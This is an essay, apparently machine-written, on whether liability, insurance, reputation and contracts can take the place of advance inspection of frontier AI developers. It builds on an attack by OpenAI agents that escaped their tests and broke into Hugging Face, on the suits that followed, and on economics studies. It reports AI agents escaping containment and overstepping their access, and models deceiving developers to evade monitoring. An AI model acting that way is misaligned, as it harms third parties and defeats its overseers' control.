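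SB 53 was already in force but applies poorly to the attack. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but counts a loss of control as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Act's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A break-in at a software company, with no reported injuries, falls well below that. Officials therefore turned to older, more general laws.

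In their letter of 3 August, the fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it could show that it ran them safely. California opened a formal investigation in September and then issued a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, joined colleagues from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI developers.

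Florida has used a lawsuit to ask for inspection in advance. It sued OpenAI in June, mostly over ChatGPT. On 28 September its attorney general asked the court in that case for a temporary order stopping OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, but *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes those cases as about how the company designed and marketed ChatGPT, especially for children.

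### The victim who did not sue

Hugging Face had an identifiable injury and a known culprit, which victims of AI often lack, but it chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences, and for complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Delangue told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest developers, and that cooperation mattered more, according to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

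The manufacturers Macaulay studied would have recognised this reasoning. A private settlement may suit both companies, but it produces no public finding or precedent and doesn't help anyone else whose systems the agents entered.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in late September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, acted after Hugging Face ruled out a lawsuit and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants a court order forbidding unauthorised access to other people's computers and is not asking for damages. No agent attacked LASST, so it has to show another injury to justify suing. It argues that briefing officials and the public about the attack took dozens of staff hours away from other work. OpenAI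 calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

The LASST case also relies on California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff who claims negligence must still show what reasonable care would have required.

Other victims depended on OpenAI to learn that they might have a claim. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. A developer that expected every such warning to bring a lawsuit would have a reason to look less hard for intrusions or to keep quiet about them. Liability needs a separate duty to disclose if victims cannot detect the harm themselves.

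### California's case

Public prosecutors can sue when victims don't, although they have their own reasons to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued on 16 November, and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that this was the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

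The claims in the suit are still allegations. The California Attorney General argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

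OpenAI's own safety statements are central to the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state says the company misled people by promising robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to contain the models, while failing to follow its internal policies. Bonta also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company understood the danger and could have foreseen the attack.

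The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. This claim could matter more for assurance in the long run because it does not depend on what the company promised, so if courts accept it, a developer could not protect itself by saying nothing about safety.

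California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, an order to end the nuisance, and the return of money or property gained through unfair competition. The penalty is $2,500 per defendant for each violation, so its effect depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. If it counted a violation by each defendant for every one of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion.

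OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for an industry-wide problem. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times and found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

The case is still at an early stage. Reuters reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, and no court has ruled on them since.

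Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before a trial, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Both would give the public some of what inspection provides, but only after an attack, and only for one company. Somebody with technical knowledge would also have to check that OpenAI obeys an order to improve monitoring. If the parties settle before trial, much of the evidence may stay private.

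Litigation is also slow. California filed its complaint about four months after the attack, which is quick for such a case, but Van der Merwe and colleagues write that several years, or even decades, can pass between filing such a claim and a final judgment. They also note that most viable claims settle, so courts develop new law slowly. A judgment in 2030 about a test in 2026 would still give developers a general reason to be careful, but it might be little help in deciding which safeguards the models of 2030 need.

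The attack is a poor test of Shavell's worry about bankruptcy. Even if OpenAI had agreed to everything Delangue asked for, it would have given $100 million in computing power, far too little to ruin a leading developer. The attack does show that a victim may not sue even when the harm is obvious, and that the firm best placed to know about a danger can overlook it.

### Turning a future judgment into a present price

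Liability insurance could help with the problem of payment. The insurer agrees to pay damages up to a limit and charges a premium that reflects the risk. The developer then has to pay now for a judgment that might come in ten years, or never.

LawAI describes two ways insurance can make a firm safer. First, the most direct way for the firm to lower its premium is to reduce its risk. Second, once an insurer has sold a policy, it benefits when accidents are avoided, so it has a reason to monitor its customers and help them take precautions. Car insurers, for example, have paid for safety training, devices that record how people drive, and research into better headlights.

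Both effects require the insurer to know what the firm is doing. The $5 billion developer in the earlier example has a 1 percent annual risk of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safeguard would halve that risk for $100 million a year. Suppose that lawsuits always succeed and that the premium equals the expected payout, with nothing added for expenses or profit.

| Insurance | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Does the developer pay for it? |
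|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | No |
| $100 billion of cover, and the insurer can check the safeguard | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion of cover, but the insurer cannot check it | $0 | No |
| $10 billion of cover, and the insurer can check the safeguard | $75 million | No |

If the insurer covers all the harm and can check for the safeguard, the safeguard cuts the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer's saving matches the benefit to society. If the insurer cannot check, it charges the same premium with or without the safeguard. The developer then has even less reason to be careful than with no insurance, because it no longer risks its own $5 billion, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer can check but covers only $10 billion, the safeguard cuts the premium by $50 million and the owners' expected loss by another $25 million, which is still not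 enough to persuade the developer to adopt it. The developer would choose the safeguard only with at least $15 billion of cover.

Insurance and inspection are therefore strong complements. Compulsory insurance mostly moves advance inspection from a public agency to an insurer with money at stake, rather than replacing it.

*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the Institute for Law and AI in AI Frontiers, proposes compulsory insurance. It responds to plans under which developers would choose and pay private organisations to certify them, in some versions in exchange for protection from lawsuits. A certifier earns its fee whether or not the developer turns out to be safe. Insurance is attractive because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer may have to pay for the damage from its own capital.

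This improves incentives, but the insurer's capital is limited too. An insurer with $10 billion that sold $100 billion of cover would collect its premiums in most years and go bankrupt in a disastrous one. It would face much the same temptation as the developer, and developers would gladly buy its cheap policies. A regulator would have to check that insurers hold enough money, which is a more familiar task than checking AI models but still a form of inspection in advance. The premium also reflects only the harm that a court would make the developer pay for. If the legal standard is unclear or victims rarely sue, expected damages will be too low, and so will the premium.

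A high price might also stop useful work. In the example, the developer would owe $500 million a year, a tenth of its value, even with the safeguard. Supporters could answer that a company unable to pay for its expected harm should not be running the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn, however, that AI development also benefits people who never pay the developer, so making the developer pay for all the harm when it keeps only part of the benefit could discourage worthwhile work.

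### Insurers are moving away from AI

Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US authorities for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, cited the difficulty of establishing liability for a "black box". These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and a policy for a frontier developer would be a different product, but insurers unwilling to cover a chatbot's wrong answers are unlikely to want to cover a catastrophe.

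*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the retreat mainly to missing information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how customers manage those models, or whether the safety controls they describe exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers learned to price the risk without developing ways to verify their customers' precautions. That history is the best evidence against relying on insurers as inspectors. Van der Merwe and colleagues also mention critics who think people often overstate how much insurers monitor and shape their customers' behaviour.

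A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on frontier AI development. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising the money through catastrophe bonds instead. Investors put up money in advance, earn a high return while nothing goes wrong, and lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could attract much more capital than insurers have, but somebody still has to estimate the risk, and investors spread around the world are poorly placed to visit a laboratory.

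Trout (2024) proposes that the government provide compulsory insurance and charge each developer according to its risk. Without private insurers, the government could set developers' incentives directly, and it can pay for a far larger disaster than any insurer can. To set the price, however, the government would have to judge each developer's safeguards, which requires the expertise that supporters of liability doubt governments have. Trout concedes that even a government could not pay for a disaster that threatened human existence.

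### What would settle the question

This question can be tested for harms that a developer could pay for. Suppose independent inspectors visited developers that already faced a serious prospect of lawsuits, and looked for missing safeguards that cost less than the harm they would prevent. Inspection would add little to liability if they found few, but liability alone would not be enough if they found many. The inspectors would have to agree beforehand on which safeguards counted as worth their cost, since almost any precaution looks worthwhile after an accident.

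The California case could answer a narrower legal question: whether dangerous testing can be a public nuisance, whatever the developer promised. A ruling that it can would make the legal standard clearer and weaken Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's argument for adding a safety rule. If the misleading-statements claim succeeded and the nuisance claim failed, developers would know that they must not exaggerate their safeguards, but not which safeguards they need. A settlement would leave the standard as unclear as it is now.

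Insurance contracts would provide another kind of evidence on whether liability can replace inspection. If premiums fell when developers added safeguards, and developers with low premiums later had fewer incidents, insurers would be doing much of an inspector's work. Uniform premiums, or policies that excluded the worst outcomes, would be evidence against this. Researchers would need to study near misses as well as lawsuits, because a handful of developers will produce too few court judgments for a useful comparison.

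If a harm is larger than everything the developer, its insurers and its investors could pay, liability alone cannot cover it, and no number of small cases can show otherwise. It is still uncertain whether harms of that size are likely enough to justify the cost of inspecting everyone.

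## Do reputation and customer contracts protect outsiders?

A customer can leave a developer without proving anything in court, so reputation might restrain developers where lawsuits fail. But customers mostly leave because they fear being treated badly themselves. A bank that launders money for a drug gang may still treat its savers well, so they have less reason to leave than if it cheated other savers. Many of the severe harms that people fear from frontier AI, such as a criminal using a model to attack a power grid, would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. Reputation protects these people only if those who deal with the developer will punish it for harming strangers.

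### What a scandal costs a company

Economists have looked for this willingness in share prices. When news of misconduct breaks, a company's market value should fall by the amount investors expect the misconduct to cost it. That amount includes fines, compensation and repairs, as well as worse future terms from customers, suppliers and lenders. Subtracting the fines, compensation and repairs from the fall leaves an estimate of the reputational loss.

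Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to companies that broke environmental rules. Share values fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties, and they fell further where the penalties were larger. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and a company's value fell by 1.69 percent on average when an allegation was first reported. In the cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26 percent of the company's value but its shares fell by only 0.62 percent, so none of the fall could be attributed to reputation. Investors may have already expected part of the penalty. Excluding cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, too little to distinguish from zero.

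The data end before social media and mainstream sustainable investing, which might have made customers and investors less tolerant of pollution. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis on more recent cases. Share prices fell by less than in the earlier cases, and the reputational loss was still insignificant. Reputational losses are much larger when companies harm investors. When companies had published false accounts, the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty, according to *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*.

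### Forty British fines

Comparisons between studies are awkward because American scandals tend to unfold over years, through rumours, investigations, charges and private lawsuits. British financial regulators used to make a single announcement after finishing an investigation and setting the penalty, and private lawsuits seldom followed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, took advantage of this. They started with 341 announcements from 2001 to early 2011 and kept those about listed companies. They then dropped any case where the news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain or other news might have moved the share price, which left 40.

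For each company, they used 260 trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then measured the unexpected change over the three days around the announcement and subtracted the fine and any compensation.

| Average, as a share of the company's value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
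| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change left after these payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

A company worth £1 billion that had harmed its customers or investors would therefore lose about £26 million of its value, of which £3 million would be fines and compensation and £23 million would be lost reputation. A company that had harmed third parties would have no detectable loss of reputation, since the small rise was not statistically significant. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation combined.

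With only fourteen cases, a modest reputational loss for third-party harm could have gone undetected. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way. Still, share price reactions differed significantly between the two groups. When Armour and colleagues controlled for company size, the payment, the industry and the financial crisis, the estimated gap in reputational loss shrank from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

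A bigger reason for caution is that neither study covers a catastrophe. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, and investors might react quite differently to a company that had caused hundreds of deaths. The environmental cases include more tangible harm, and the results were in the same direction.

In a column for VoxEU, the researchers concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers or investors. The worked example from earlier sections supports this. If the developer loses no business after discovery, the law has to impose the entire loss of 50. An audit that doubles the chance of discovery halves the required penalty to 25, but it does nothing to protect outsiders if there is no penalty at all.

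### Buyers who cannot tell what they needed

Customers may also fail to protect themselves. A driver can tell whether a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. Economists call such services credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment on them with 936 students.

Each buyer had an even chance of needing an expensive service or a cheap one, and only the seller learned which. The expensive service cost the seller 6 to provide and the cheap one 2. Adequate service was worth 10 to the buyer. A buyer who needed the expensive service but received the cheap one gained nothing and still had to pay. Groups of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds.

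The researchers tested every combination of four conditions. With liability, a seller could not provide inadequate service. With verifiability, buyers could see which service they had received, so a seller could not charge for a different one. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and with competition, they could choose among the four sellers. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

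| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability had by far the largest effect. Adding reputation alone had no statistically significant effect in any row of the table. Competition lowered prices, but without liability, sellers still provided inadequate service to many buyers who needed the expensive one.

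Reputation and competition together raised the result from 16 to 46 percent where buyers could verify the service, but had no effect where buyers could not. This fits the argument that better evidence makes market pressure more effective. Even with verification, the combination achieved only about half as much as liability alone.

"Liability" in this experiment was much stronger than a right to sue. It was closer to an inspection system that never fails, because sellers could not provide inadequate service. Buyers never had to hire a lawyer, prove negligence or worry that the seller would go bankrupt. Reputation was weaker than in most real markets, because buyers knew only their own experience and could not warn one another.

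The students who acted as buyers could at least see when a service had failed. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their experiment with research on goods such as dolphin-friendly tuna, whose buyers know what they want but never find out whether they got it. A developer's promise about how it tests unreleased models is more like the tuna, so customers are probably even worse at enforcing it than the students were. The experiment also had no outsiders whom a bad service could hurt.

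### Customers of frontier developers

A company that pays for access to a model can judge whether the model writes good code, and will care if it leaks confidential data. The company has less reason to care whether the developer lets criminals misuse the model against somebody else. A developer with weak protections against misuse resembles the banks that British regulators fined for weak controls on money laundering, since in both cases some of the firm's clients harm strangers.

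Reputation may protect outsiders better against loss of control, because the same weakness threatens customers too. After the Hugging Face attack, a customer could reasonably wonder what similar agents might do inside its own systems, so even a selfish customer has a reason to react. How well reputation works may therefore depend on the type of failure, and it will be weakest against harms that customers are confident they can avoid.

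Total revenue is a poor guide to how customers react, because growing demand for better models can offset the loss of cautious buyers. Cancelled contracts would be better evidence, as would bids that buyers scored lower because the developer had harmed outsiders. A researcher would also have to separate buyers who feared for themselves from those who objected to the harm itself.

### A warning on the eve of a share offering

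On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, made an unusually direct appeal to investors in a statement that ended by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists among the statement's signatories the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

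The signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation as a careful developer to win over investors, employees and the public while it retreated from its commitments. In February, the company had removed a promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. The signatories also objected to its pursuit of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

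The offering still raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The company was worth $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

This rise does not show that investors are indifferent to harm to outsiders. Armour and colleagues needed 260 days of trading before each announcement to know how a share normally moved, but Anthropic's shares had no trading history, so there was no market price from before the statement to compare with. Much of the statement's content was also already known, and the offer price may have reflected it. If investors had marked the company down by 2.31 percent, the average reputational loss in the British cases of harm to customers or investors, it would have lost about $40 billion of value, but that loss would have been impossible to detect within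 a first-day rise of roughly 17 percent.

Even the expected direction of the effect is unclear. In its filing for the offering, Anthropic said that a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, could be a competitive advantage. An investor who believed the signatories about recursive self-improvement might therefore have paid more for the shares. The statement also revealed no new accident. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement was a judgement of the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

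### Resignations and the people who stay

Staff are better placed than customers or investors to notice a broken promise, and a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, Fortune (2026) reports. WPXI reports that Coxon accused both of "gambling with our lives" and warned that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

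Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Coxon's resignation with an essay that called for the whole industry to slow down and supported placing independent evaluators inside Anthropic and other laboratories. This is some of the better evidence that a developer responds to criticism made on behalf of outsiders, since Coxon was not complaining about harm to customers. But an essay is easy to publish, and it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic gave evaluators lasting access and the freedom to publish bad results, or accepted a delay that cost it money. WPXI also reports that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

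Resignation can also make a company less safe if the researchers who leave are the ones most likely to object to the next risky decision. Suppose 20 researchers on a team would report a skipped safeguard, and 10 of them resign in protest. The public learns of their general concern, but only 10 people who would report a violation remain inside. The protest helps outsiders if it changes the company's policy or leads to better checks. Otherwise, it may lower the chance of discovering a specific breach.

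Whistleblowing lets staff report a problem without leaving, but a company can discourage it by contract. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the signer to criticise the company. Such an agreement weakens reputational enforcement because it stops the people who know most about the company from criticising it.

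### A public report card

The Index is meant to help outsiders compare developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. These are some of the grades the Future of Life Institute published.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
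| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" is about plans for keeping control of far more capable AI, and it was the weakest area across the industry.

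A report card restrains companies only if someone acts on it. The four highest-ranked companies have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which then encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Public criticism was evidently too weak to preserve these pledges, though the companies might have retreated further without it.

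Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and several companies published fuller safety frameworks. These signs of improvement came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so they cannot be attributed to the ratings alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the Index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

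The reviewers also depend heavily on what companies disclose. A developer can raise its grade by publishing a better policy, but outsiders may not know whether its staff follow it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. A buyer looking for a reliable model may therefore ignore the scores.

Anthropic received the highest grade in the Index but was criticized in the November statement. These judgments are compatible because the Index compares companies with one another and with the reviewers' standards, while the signatories compared Anthropic with its own promises. But a developer that never promised to pause cannot be criticized for breaking that promise. If broken promises attract more anger than promises never made, concern for reputation may lead developers to promise less.

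### What a contract can do for a stranger

Safety terms in a customer's contract might protect outsiders as a side effect, for instance if a safeguard that a hospital paid for also ran on the version everyone else used. But the hospital decides whether to enforce the term, and may prefer to accept a discount instead.

In the most prominent recent case, the customer wanted to remove restrictions that the developer wanted to keep. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The White House demanded that Anthropic remove some of its restrictions on the US Department of Defense's use of its models, and The National reported in November 2026 that the resulting legal battle was continuing.

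Anthropic's willingness to fight suggests that a developer will sometimes accept losses to keep a limit that mainly protects other people. The case also shows that such a limit is fragile. The government could have used its buying power to demand more protection for people outside the deal, whom it is supposed to represent, but it demanded fewer restrictions. Another supplier may accept the terms that one developer refuses. The people a limit on surveillance would protect take no part in the negotiation and may never learn what the final contract allows.

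Outsiders usually cannot enforce a customer's contract either. American courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties intended it to benefit them, not merely because they would have gained from it. In the 1928 New York case *Moch v. Rensselaer Water Company*, a water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants. The pressure was too low during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. The court rejected the warehouse owner's claim because the company owed its contractual duty to the city.

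The rule is sensible because without it, a supplier paid for one modest contract could face claims from a whole city. The parties can choose to give outsiders rights, but a developer has little reason to offer them and a customer has little reason to pay for them. The parties can also usually change or cancel such a term before any outsider knows about it. An injured outsider may still sue for negligence, but must then prove what reasonable care required without relying on the contract's more precise promise.

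A contract is more useful to outsiders if it gives someone the job of enforcing it. Companies on London's Alternative Investment Market, a stock market for smaller firms, agreed when they joined to obey the exchange's rules and pay any fines it imposed. Government buyers could similarly ask developers to accept audits and fixed penalties. The London example is only partly encouraging, though, because Armour and colleagues note that the exchange had used its powers in only seven cases before April 2010.

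### Does a bad name reach regulators and legislators?

Defenders of reputation can reply that it matters to more people than customers and investors. A developer known for carelessness may struggle to recruit staff, and it may also attract more inspections and provoke stricter laws. Outsiders would then benefit from the developer's efforts to protect its reputation, even if no customer ever left.

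The share price studies count partly against this reply. If investors had expected a scandal to bring costly new rules or drive away valuable staff, share prices should have fallen, but the British cases of third-party harm produced no detectable fall. This evidence applies imperfectly to AI because British financial rules already existed, whereas legislators are still deciding how to govern frontier developers, so a single incident could influence the law more. California's lawsuit shows that an official can use a developer's public promises against it, but the attack might have led to a suit whatever OpenAI's reputation.

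A convincing test of reputation's effect on staff would follow hiring and departures at several developers after an incident that harmed only outsiders. If reputation matters, the developer responsible should lose more researchers than its rivals, or have to pay more to keep them, after allowing for differences in pay and prospects. Exit interviews would help show whether safety was the reason. A few well-known resignations cannot settle this, because researchers who leave quietly for a higher salary attract less attention.

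It is hard to tell whether regulators are responding to a developer's reputation or to evidence. An agency that investigates a developer after a serious accident may simply be responding to the accident. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare incidents of similar severity that received different amounts of publicity, or developers with similar records but different public images. To study legislators, they could compare drafts of a bill from before and after a scandal and check whether the new text addresses what went wrong. They would also need to know which developers the law burdens. A strict law that burdens every developer equally protects outsiders, but gives a careless developer little reason to fear for its own reputation.

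If this reply is right, reputation protects strangers largely by making inspection more likely or legal penalties larger. That protection would still depend on officials with the power to act, so reputation would complement the law but be a poor replacement for it.

After Anthropic's shares have traded for about a year, researchers will be able to estimate how the price normally moves, which will allow a better test of how investors react to harm to outsiders. The researchers would need an unexpected announcement of such harm, with the legal penalty known at once, and a comparable announcement of harm to customers. One listed developer may not produce enough of these announcements for a reliable average, so for some time the best evidence may be what developers do at their own expense when only outsiders are at risk.

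## Does law strengthen or weaken voluntary safety commitments?

If reputation protects strangers mostly by bringing in officials, it matters a lot how legal enforcement affects a developer's own promises. A penalty gives the developer another reason to keep its word, but may also weaken the developer's existing reasons or lead it to promise less next time. Experiments with parents and students lend some support to these worries, but evidence from American factories suggests that unenforced promises may have little value anyway.

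### A fine that made parents later

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted the parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay with any child still there. After four weeks, six centres picked at random began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they dropped the fine without explanation. The other four centres never charged one.

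| Average number of late parents per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations but could not decide between them. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine gave parents reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after it was removed. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that decent people don't exploit, and now saw it as a service for sale. To explain why lateness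 stayed high after the fine was removed, this explanation must also assume that people who start treating something as a commodity keep doing so when its price falls to zero.

The fine was small at a time when a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and the fine for illegal parking was 75. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough charge would have reduced lateness. How a centre introduces a fine may also matter. A French city fined late parents without seeing the Haifa result. It charged more for longer delays and for richer families, explained the trouble that lateness caused staff, and kept exclusion as a last resort.

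### Enforcement that is neither weak nor strong

In Haifa every late parent paid, but most legal penalties are less certain. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) tested how behavior changes with the chance of enforcement. In the experiment, 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard played a game in pairs. The first player decides whether to offer a contract. Without one, each player gets $0.50. If there is a contract, the second player can keep it, which pays both players $1.50, or break it. A random draw then decides whether the breach is punished. If it isn't, the second player gets $2.50 and the first gets $0.20. If it is, a "court" compensates the first player in full and leaves the second with $1.20.

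Bohnet and colleagues set the chance of enforcement at 10, 50 or 90 percent. The table shows what each player can expect from a breach.

| Chance of enforcement | Second player's expected payoff from breaking the contract | First player's expected payoff if the contract is broken | What purely selfish players would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 | The second would break it, so the first offers nothing |
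| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 | The second breaks it, but the first still offers it |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 | The second keeps it, and the first offers it |

Cheats prosper when enforcement is middling. The court is too unreliable to deter the second player, who earns only $1.50 by being honest, but reliable enough that the first player does better by offering a contract to a known cheat than by walking away with $0.50. First players therefore don't have to be careful about whom they deal with. When enforcement is weak, they should deal only with people they trust, so a reputation for honesty becomes valuable.

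These are the results of the first three rounds, in the sessions where students changed partners every time.

| Enforcement | Contracts offered, out of those possible | Contracts kept | Kept, as a share of those offered | Kept, as a share of those possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (10%) | 41 of 81 | 21 | 51% | 26% |
| Medium (50%) | 78 of 84 | 25 | 32% | 30% |
| Strong (90%) | 42 of 42 | 36 | 86% | 86% |

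Students broke their contracts most often under medium enforcement, as the theory predicts. But weak enforcement did better than medium only when measured as a share of the contracts that first players offered. Half of the first players offered none, and as a share of all possible deals, the two regimes did about equally badly. The pattern also depends on the university. At Harvard, students kept 61 percent of contracts under weak enforcement and 43 percent under medium. At Berkeley, they did slightly better under medium enforcement, keeping eight of 38 contracts compared with one of eight under weak.

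The later rounds are better evidence for the theory. From the fourth round every group played under weak enforcement, and the share of offered contracts that students kept rose from 41 percent to 77 percent by the ninth. Thirty-three of the 69 second players who changed partners each round went from breaking contracts to keeping them, and none of the 33 went back. The reason for the change is less clear. In the theory, honesty spreads because first players can recognise honest partners, and Bohnet and colleagues show that the result reverses if the signs of honesty are too unreliable. The students were anonymous and learned only the totals for each round, so they couldn't select honest partners. Some may have started keeping contracts because they noticed that people stopped offering them after a run of breaches.

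### Are companies like parents and students?

The explanation based on guilt applies less easily to companies than the one based on information, because a company feels no shame when it pays to get out of an obligation. Its engineers may, though, and if they had treated a safeguard as a professional duty, they might put less thought into it once the legal department became responsible for it.

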